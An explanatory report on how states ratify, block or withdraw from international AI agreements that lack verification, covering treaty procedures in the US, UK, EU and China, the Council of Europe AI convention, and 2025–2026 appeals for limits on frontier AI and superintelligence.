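# International AI agreements without verification: ratification, opposition and withdrawal

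## How states ratify treaties and what verification means

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between governments about how they, or the companies under their jurisdiction, develop and use artificial intelligence. Proposals range from exchanging incident reports to limiting frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and banning superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks). An agreement without verification includes no way to check whether the other parties keep their promises. By early December 2026, no treaty limiting the development of frontier AI had come to a ratification vote.

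Governments and their advisers disagree about how to approach AI agreements while the means to verify them are missing. Some would refuse any AI treaty that nobody can verify. Some would develop the means of verification before ratifying, while others would commit now and add verification later. Another group would rely on agreements between leaders instead of treaties. All these positions draw on the established procedures by which states bind themselves and on the vocabulary that arms negotiators developed for checking on one another.

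On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence and other non-statutory documents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. An American text on "super intelligence" from late 2026 may therefore be about AI in general rather than the superhuman systems that campaigners want to prohibit.

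### From negotiation to entry into force

Suppose that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union negotiate a treaty under which none of them will allow a training run above a fixed amount of computation. In a training run, a developer uses a large bank of chips to produce a model. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (text published by the UK government, 1980) governs when such a promise is binding. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The definition does not require verification, so a treaty without it is as binding as one with inspectors. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

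During negotiations, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can act for their states without further proof of authority, while most other negotiators need a document of "full powers". The negotiators adopt the text by unanimous consent or, at an international conference, by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. A delegation that votes for the text agrees to its wording, but its government has no obligations under it yet.

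Signature can bind a state at once if the treaty gives it that effect, but a treaty this important would almost certainly require ratification as well. Signature would then create only a limited interim duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. How much this would restrain an AI developer is debatable. If a signatory's leading company began an enormous training run in the months before the limit took effect, other signatories could call that an attempt to defeat the treaty's purpose. The signatory could answer that the limit did not apply yet and that everyone expected a last run. It could also end the duty by announcing that it will not join.

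The next step is domestic approval, which each country arranges in its own way and which has no effect abroad. The state then consents to be bound through ratification, which is an international act, although people often use the word for a legislature's vote. To ratify, a government exchanges a signed instrument with the other side or deposits it with the state or organization that keeps the treaty's records.

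A state that has ratified a treaty takes on its main obligations only when the treaty enters into force. The treaty's terms set when this happens, and they often require a certain number of ratifications. Until then the interim duty continues, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. If an AI treaty required ratification by every major AI power, any one of them could delay it for the rest, but if it required fewer, the first states to ratify might be bound by a limit that their main rival had not accepted.

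### Four domestic procedures

In the United States, the president negotiates and signs treaties and decides whether to send them to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by Congress's research staff, describes the Senate's procedure. A treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or can leave it alone, as there is no deadline. Bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, but a treaty stays with the Senate until the Senate takes final action on it or agrees to return it to the president. If a Congress ends after the committee has reported a treaty but before the full Senate has finished considering it, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again.

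On the floor, senators may first amend the treaty's text, though they often agree to skip that stage. They then take up a resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate gives its advice and consent. Most steps before the final vote, including adding reservations and other conditions to the resolution, need only a simple majority, or 51 votes if all 100 senators take part. The final vote needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting, or 67 of 100, so 34 senators can block approval. Approval allows the president to ratify the treaty but does not require it, so the country is not yet bound.

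No party is near the 67 Senate seats needed to approve a treaty. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the Democrats at 56 seats after the November 2026 elections. He was writing about legislation, but overriding a veto takes the same number of senators as approving a treaty. On his count, an AI treaty would need eleven more votes even if every Democrat supported it.

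Under the UK's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, the government can ratify a treaty without Parliament voting in favour. A minister lays the treaty before both Houses with an explanatory memorandum and waits 21 sitting days, counting only days on which both Houses sit. If neither House resolves against ratification in that time, the government may ratify. If only the House of Lords objects, the government may still ratify once the minister lays a statement explaining why the treaty should go ahead. If the House of Commons objects, the minister's statement starts another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again. It can repeat this for as long as a majority is willing to do so. Neither House can amend the treaty under the Act. In exceptional cases, a minister can bypass the procedure, unless either House has already voted against the treaty.

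In the European Union, the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, controls every stage of the process. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated version, European Union, 2020) gives the Council the power to open negotiations, direct the negotiator, authorize signature and conclude the agreement. "Conclusion" is the EU's counterpart of ratification. According to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*, the agreement then binds both the EU institutions and the member states.

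The European Parliament's role depends on the subject of the agreement. Parliament can block an agreement by refusing consent if the agreement covers a field in which Parliament legislates jointly with the Council. In other fields it gives only an opinion, and the Council can proceed without one if Parliament misses the time limit. Mańko (2024), in *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements*, explains that Parliament has no active role in agreements that fall exclusively under foreign and security policy, only a right to information.

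This classification could decide the outcome for the imagined treaty. The EU passed its AI Act through the joint legislative procedure, so a treaty that regulates how companies train models would probably need Parliament's consent and a qualified majority in the Council. If negotiators framed it purely as a security treaty, Parliament would lose its veto, but each national government would gain one because the Council would generally have to act unanimously. If the treaty also covered defence or other powers that the member states have kept, each of them would probably have to ratify it too. Any member state or EU institution involved can ask the Court of Justice beforehand whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's own treaties. An adverse opinion blocks the agreement unless it or the EU's treaties are amended.

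China's basic rules are in the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the law on the procedure for concluding treaties. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves the Chinese draft before negotiations and must approve it again if the talks change it substantially. After signature, the State Council examines the treaty and refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises the legislature's powers between its annual sessions. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify, and the law sets no deadline for that decision. The president then ratifies in accordance with it. This route covers political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties have agreed that it needs ratification. Many lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval.

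The Communist Party's leadership probably has more control over the decision than the formal sequence suggests. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). The Standing Committee's rules of procedure commit it to uphold the Party's leadership (National People's Congress, 2022). A limit on frontier AI would surely count as a vital interest. If the Party leadership approved it, a public defeat in the Standing Committee would be very surprising.

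### How opponents block a treaty

The most straightforward way to stop a signed treaty is to vote it down. In the United States, this takes 34 votes in a full Senate. In the United Kingdom, a majority of the House of Commons must keep renewing its objection. The European Parliament can block agreements that require its consent by refusing it. The drawback for opponents is that they must assemble their votes in public and take responsibility for the result.

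A government can avoid the ratification process by never submitting the treaty. No American court or committee can make a president send a treaty to the Senate, and a president may not want to submit one that a predecessor signed. Wiblin describes Trump as strongly against pacing frontier AI development or any binding AI regulation, so at present his view matters more than the number of senators in favor. In China, opposition within the Party leadership would most likely end a treaty before it reached the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, and outsiders might never learn why.

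A treaty can also stall because nobody in the legislature schedules a vote on it. In the US, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee can hold a treaty for decades without voting, so no senator has to go on record. In the UK, by contrast, a treaty goes through if Parliament doesn't object in time, and because the government controls most of the time in the Commons, a motion against the treaty may never be debated. *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an opinion article in PoliticsHome, describes the UK as an international outlier for this weakness.

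The last method is to approve the treaty on conditions that the other side will refuse. Suppose a majority of senators adds a requirement that China admit American inspectors to its data centres before the president ratifies. The resolution might then pass with well over 67 votes, because senators who dislike the treaty can vote for the resolution, confident that China will refuse. This is the most likely form of opposition to a treaty without verification, since a demand for inspectors looks like an improvement and some of its supporters would mean it as one. The legal effect depends on whether the condition binds only the president or changes the obligation between the parties, which is a matter for the law of reservations.

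### Agreements that need no ratification vote

The great majority of international agreements that the United States enters are executive agreements, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2018) explains that these agreements bind the country under international law, but that the executive branch enters them without submitting them to the Senate for advice and consent. It is unclear which subjects a president must take to the Senate, and presidents and Congress have mostly settled the matter between themselves rather than in court.

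A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding, so it needs no ratification. A government that breaks one may lose trust and face retaliation, but it has not violated international law. Britain's 2010 Act applies only to agreements that are binding under international law, so ministers can make political commitments without laying them before Parliament. The US Congress has only recently begun to require reports on such commitments, and the requirement has substantial gaps.

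In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is the clearest AI example of a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed the same month, differs because it is a voluntary arrangement between a government and firms, with no foreign state involved.

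### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People debating AI often use "monitoring", "verification" and "enforcement" as synonyms, which causes much confusion. Monitoring is collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is meeting its obligations. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation.

In the imagined case of a limit on training runs, monitoring is what an American satellite does when it photographs a new data centre in western China and records the heat from its cooling plant. This goes on whether or not a treaty exists. Verification is the work of analysts who estimate how many chips the site holds, compare the estimate with other intelligence, and conclude that the site has probably exceeded the permitted computation. It needs the treaty, because without an agreed limit there is nothing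 to measure the site against. If Washington then protests, tightens its export controls or declares itself free of the limit, it is enforcing the treaty. A state can be good at one of these and poor at another. It may have excellent photographs but no way to interpret them, or full proof of a violation but no response that it dares to make.

Agreements differ in how much checking they allow, and nearly all fit one of four levels, from least to most intrusive.

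1. No checking. The text states the obligation and stops. Each party has the other's word, along with anything it happens to learn. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, is the standard example.

2. Self-reporting. Each government declares what it has, such as the location of large data centres or the size of recent training runs, and nobody else confirms the declaration. This is worth something, since a false report creates a lie that a defector or a leak may later expose. But governments can report only what they know. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article on the US–China incident channel, points out that no American federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main US testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million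 for its British counterpart. In China several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI, some of them lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

3. National technical means. A state uses its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence methods without the other side's help. The American–Soviet arms agreements of 1972 relied on these methods and prohibited interference with them. Their weakness is that a government may know of a violation and be unable to prove it in public without revealing how it knows.

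4. Inspections. People or instruments from another party, or from an international body, enter the sites themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in this way. Inspections give the best evidence and demand the most from the host, which must open its secrets to a rival.

The ladder ranks checks by how intrusive they are, but a high step does not guarantee that the checking is good enough. American officials judge that by the standard of effective verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the Senate its best-known definition in 1988: the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The standard tolerates small violations but is meant to exclude breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a decisive prohibited advantage.

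The timing requirement can be written as an inequality. Let *D* be the longest time that a serious violation could continue before the other side detects it, *R* the time that an adequate response takes, and *B* the time that the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. Verification is effective when *D* + *R* < *B*. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors visit every six months and always recognize a violation, that the other side needs four months to catch up, and that a prohibited training programme gives the violator a decisive advantage after eight. The treaty then misses the standard by two months, even though it has the highest level of verification. A treaty without inspectors could meet the standard if violations progressed slowly and satellites could detect them.

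Missile silos came close to that second case, but AI development does not. Silos take a long time to dig, stay in place and have one purpose, so satellites can count them. A large data centre is also hard to hide because of its size, power lines and cooling equipment, but the building does not show what the chips inside are doing. The same machines can answer customers' questions, train a permitted model or train a prohibited one. The finished model is a file that can be copied and moved in secret, whereas a missile needs a vehicle and a launcher. Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so even an accurate chip count becomes a weaker guide each year to what the chips' owner can build. Most of the work also takes place inside private companies, which guard their methods from competitors and, to a large extent, from their own governments. These obstacles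 do not make checking impossible. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

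## The Council of Europe convention: an AI treaty ratified without inspections

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law as the only binding international treaty on AI. It is number 225 in the treaty series of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The European Parliament approved the convention although it has no inspectors. The convention does not limit the development of frontier AI, but it is the best available example of a legislature voting on a binding AI commitment that no outsider can check.

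In December 2021, a Council of Europe committee adopted a paper on what a legal framework for AI might contain. The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments take decisions, then told a successor committee to draft a convention made up mainly of general principles and "conducive to innovation". According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the European Union took part in the talks, as did eleven states from outside the organization: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American countries. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. China did not take part. It could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree.

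The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on May 17, 2024. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5 and gained ten signatories that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### What the parties must do

The convention's full text appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must cover matters such as privacy, equality, transparency and responsibility for harm. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Parties must also have procedures to identify and reduce risks, with testing before first use where appropriate.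 They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but a government that does so and decides against a ban has complied.

The convention's obligations are much easier to accept because states can "maintain" existing measures. Suppose a city uses an AI system to screen applications for welfare payments. The state must ensure that a rejected applicant can find out what the system did and challenge the result. If its data protection and administrative law already allow this, the government may not have to change anything. The Council of Europe confirms that existing law can be enough, that administrative guidance can count as a measure, and that no provision is intended to create new human rights. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street Chambers, describes the treaty's language as largely that of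 encouragement and promotion.

Duties this general would give an inspector little to measure, because "adequate transparency" has no numerical threshold, unlike a limit on the number of chips. Two honest governments could have all the facts and still disagree about whether a third was complying.

### What the convention leaves out

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration later. The Council of Europe notes that the second option does not necessarily require legislation and may include voluntary measures. A government that wanted to rely on its companies' own promises could therefore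 reasonably argue that the text allows it.

Three signatories have filed declarations, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies. The EU intends to do the same by enforcing its AI Act on those who sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify them.

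The exemption for security is wider. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, although other international law still governs them. The convention does not cover national defence at all. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention covers only the civilian ones.

The exemption for research has drawn less comment, but it matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains an extremely capable model and keeps it in the laboratory would normally be exempt. Parties are still supposed to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks from research.

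Critics have focused on the convention's treatment of private companies and national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, calls the choice the treaty gives states over companies a "get-out clause". Even the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which warmly welcomed the draft, pointed out that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

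### How the parties check on one another

A party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the governments that have ratified, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report describes what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. The Conference will decide the report's format, but it cannot exist until the convention enters into force. It then has twelve months to adopt its rules by consensus, and it has no fixed timetable for meetings.

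The Conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations are not binding, though the Council of Europe expects parties to consider them in good faith. Governments that disagree about compliance must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means, and can ask the Conference to help. The convention has no court of its own and no penalties.

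Most of the supervision is domestic. Each party must set up or designate at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This could be a serious check, because a well-funded data protection authority can demand documents that no foreign inspector would see. But the government chooses the body, which may be part of a government department, and other parties have no right to its files. Between states, the convention relies on self-reporting, the second of the four levels of checking. A government that doubts another's report can ask questions about it but cannot send inspectors.

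### The European Parliament's vote

The EU signed the convention in 2024, and in June 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU ratify it, which required the European Parliament's consent. Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties recommended approval in the *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). The co-rapporteurs were José Cepeda, a Spanish Socialist, and Paulo Cunha, a Portuguese member of the centre-right European People's Party. Parliament gave its consent on March 11, 2026, with 455 members in favour, 101 against and 74 abstaining, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

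Their main argument was that the convention fitted existing EU law. Before the vote, Szczepanski's *Council of Europe AI Convention* (2026) reported that the committees considered it compatible with the AI Act, and that it let the EU promote a global framework without reopening its own rules. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that the convention sets a global baseline and that EU law already goes further. Cepeda and Cunha saw approval as a sign of the EU's commitment to safe AI with democratic values at its core. Dimitris Tsiodras, a Greek member of the European People's Party, told reporters that the convention would support safe development, innovation and social progress, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* (2026).

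The opponents' motives are harder to establish because Newsbeast and European Interest quote only supporters, and the vote totals do not show whether the 101 opponents thought the convention went too far or not far enough. Some may have disliked any new international regulation of AI, while others may have shared the critics' view of the exemptions. Their votes therefore cannot be counted as votes against unverifiable treaties.

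Verification seems to have been almost absent from the public debate. Supporters did not defend the lack of inspectors, and the critics named above wanted wider coverage rather than stronger checks. Some governments even saw loose obligations as an advantage. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the flexibility to adapt measures to national institutions and called it crucial for effective implementation, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција* (2026).

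The little supervision that the convention provides may be slowing ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests that governments are wary of the Conference of the Parties. The Conference cannot punish anyone, but it would monitor how governments apply the convention and could gradually develop common expectations that limit their freedom at home. This is an interpretation, and the article cites no government that has given this reason. If it is right, governments are hesitating because they expect too much scrutiny, whereas the usual complaint about arms treaties is that they provide too little.

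### One ratification out of 21 signatories

The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU deposited its instrument on May 15, 2026, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. Albania signed a month later, becoming the convention's 21st signatory. In late October, Overheid.nl still listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified.

| Group | Signatories | Ratified by late October 2026 |
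|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| International organizations | European Union | European Union |

The convention is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. None of its 27 members has signed separately. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, which starts once the required ratifications are complete. If four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified on December 15, 2026, it would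 take effect on April 1, 2027.

Some websites misreport the convention's ratification status. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claims in an August 2025 update that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on November 1, 2025. It lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed.

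The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under the Biden administration. Overheid.nl still lists the signature and shows no ratification or termination, and the Trump administration appears to have taken no further action. A president who opposes binding AI regulation has no reason to seek approval for the convention and gains little by renouncing it. In principle, the United States still has an interim duty not to defeat the convention's purpose, but the obligations are so flexible that it is difficult to think of an ordinary AI policy that would violate that duty.

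No legislature is known to have rejected the convention, so the delay elsewhere is probably due more to governments than to hostile votes. The British government has not ratified more than two years after signing, although it does not need a parliamentary vote in favour. North Macedonia planned a legal analysis and changes to national law before ratification. Portfolio describes Jimoh's idea of "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but for now works mostly as a signal. A government gains some reputation by signing and can postpone the effort of ratifying. The EU could ratify first because it had already done most of that work in passing the AI Act.

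### Why the case transfers only partly to frontier AI

The convention shows that a legislature will approve a binding AI treaty without inspections when compliance is easy and the treaty does not cover security. A treaty that limited training runs would meet neither condition.

If a party to the convention lets its police use a discriminatory AI system, the victims are mostly people under its own jurisdiction. The other parties may object, but they are no less safe than before and have no reason to let their own police discriminate in response. The inequality for effective verification, *D* + *R* < *B*, does not apply here because there is no decisive advantage to gain and so no *B*. Under a limit on training runs, by contrast, a government that complied would give up capabilities that its rival might be acquiring in secret. A violation would harm the government that complied, and the harm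 would grow for as long as the violation went unnoticed.

The convention can also rely on people to notice violations. A rejected welfare applicant has a reason to complain, and journalists and courts can pursue the case. In most of Europe, someone who exhausts the national courts can then take a human rights claim to the European Court of Human Rights. Many people never learn that an AI system affected them, but this system still produces evidence without foreign inspectors. A secret training run has no comparable victim, and the people best placed to report it would be employees, who might be risking their careers or freedom.

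The convention's subject matter also barely overlaps with that of an arms control agreement. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization whose statute excludes national defence, so it was never likely to produce one. A military training programme would fall under the convention's defence exemption, and a private laboratory's unreleased model would normally fall under its research exemption. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention acquired no obligation directed at general-purpose AI by doing so. Stoyanova's legal analysis, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private companies.

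The European Parliament has also adopted a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Nuclear non-proliferation depends heavily on international inspectors, so members who accepted a human rights convention without inspections may well expect stronger verification in a security treaty. However, the resolution dealt with many other subjects, and the vote did not test opinion on verification.

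Competition between states could still connect the two cases. Portfolio's article suggests that governments are especially cautious about international rules when their competitors are slower to accept similar obligations. If that worry can delay a convention that exempts defence, security and most research, it would be a much greater obstacle to a treaty that required a government to stop its leading laboratory in the middle of a race.

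## What experts and legislators have asked for

No government has put a treaty limiting frontier AI to its legislature, but many people have asked governments to negotiate limits. Since September 2025, scientists, public figures, employees of AI companies and members of several legislatures have published appeals for restraint. Most of them endorsed a goal rather than a specific treaty, so their signatures can't be added up as support for a single treaty. The appeals also differ greatly in how much attention they give to checking compliance.

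### The call for red lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. They define a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

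More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed the call. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. In China, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI developer Z.ai have signed, though neither can commit the Chinese government.

This appeal is the most explicit about verification. In their answers to common questions, the organizers propose that any treaty include a list of prohibitions, auditable verification methods and an independent body to oversee it. They suggest a technical inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also warn that these answers may not reflect every signatory's view, and the campaign endorses no specific red line.

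Some red lines are much easier to verify than others. One of the organizers' examples is a ban on AI systems that deceive users into thinking they are human, which anyone can test for in a public chatbot. Another is a ban on giving AI control over nuclear launches, which the American and Chinese leaders accepted in principle in 2024. Verifying that ban would require examining a rival's nuclear command system, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. A strict requirement that red lines be verifiable would therefore exclude some of the organizers' examples.

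The organizers would also accept a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, as the result for 2026, though either would only begin work on a treaty. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for an international agreement and hoped to conclude one a year later, so governments will almost certainly miss the original target.

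An earlier statement by Chinese and Western scientists gave more detail about enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposed that countries should have access to global markets only if their AI regulations passed an international audit. This would give governments a commercial reason to comply, but an audit of a country's regulations would not prove that its government had no secret AI programme.

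### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg covered the statement the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

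The early signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio along with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The sentence could draw such a broad coalition partly because it does not mention governments, treaties or verification. A signatory could want an American law, a treaty with or without inspectors, or a promise by the companies. The signatories also disagree about whether they have asked for a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures.

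Advocates of particular treaties have written much more detailed proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and commit its parties to negotiating an international agency to enforce it, so the ban would be agreed before the agency existed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text for postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. Signing the one-sentence Statement doesn't commit anyone to either proposal. A scientist could sign it and still think that limiting computation is the wrong approach, since better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit.

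### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun human understanding and control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that progress. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

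The letter's signatories want governments to have the option of a slowdown later, but they do not ask for one now or specify what the tools should be. The letter does not use the word "verification", although some signatories clearly have it in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text and comments from several signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". His colleague Dean Ball thought an arrangement could begin with just the United States and China.

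Other comments show that the signatories need to agree on very little. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy signed while opposing any permanent halt. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, signed because governments might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Both can reasonably support preparing the tools, but they might vote differently on almost any treaty that used them.

The number of signatures is impressive, but the signatories are a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz quotes a count that Andrew Trask made soon after the launch, using LinkedIn figures for total staff. It found that roughly 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Senior researchers were probably overrepresented among the signatories. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, not wanted to take a public position, or never seen the letter.

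### What a scientist's signature can show

When the people who build AI systems warn that the systems may become uncontrollable, their warning is good evidence that the danger deserves serious attention. They know the technology, and many of them would lose money or status if governments acted. The evidence is weaker when company executives sign such a warning, because critics suspect large AI companies of wanting rules that would hold back smaller competitors. The Next Web describes this as an accusation rather than a proven motive. Even a sincere signature does not settle how large the risk is, since other experts disagree.

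A signature is much weaker evidence about whether a treaty could be enforced. Hinton is an authority on how neural networks learn, but he has no special knowledge of whether American intelligence could find a hidden Chinese data centre, or whether the Senate would trust its conclusions. Answering those questions requires experience of inspections, intelligence and diplomacy. Ahmet Üzümcü, who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has such experience as a former head of the organization that inspects chemical weapons sites. His support suggests that he considers enforceable limits worth pursuing, but the call does not propose a particular inspection system for him to endorse.

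Employees of AI companies could contribute more specific knowledge, since they know what a large training run requires and which parts would be difficult to conceal. "Pacing the Frontier", the appeal with the most direct technical expertise behind it, states that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. The appeal therefore supports preparing for an agreement, but also the view that one made today would be difficult to enforce.

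### Proposals in the US Congress

On September 23, 2026, the day before a planned summit between President Trump and President Xi, Senator Chris Van Hollen and 16 fellow Democratic senators wrote to Trump, asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier AI. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development.

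*Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes senators' request that Trump's talks with Xi cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". The senators compared the task to the nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, which produced agreements with ways to check compliance. They did not want domestic safeguards to wait for the outcome of the talks.

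The senators had asked for a "formal agreement", which could be either a treaty or an executive agreement. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on fell well short of this request.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, after announcing the plan on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

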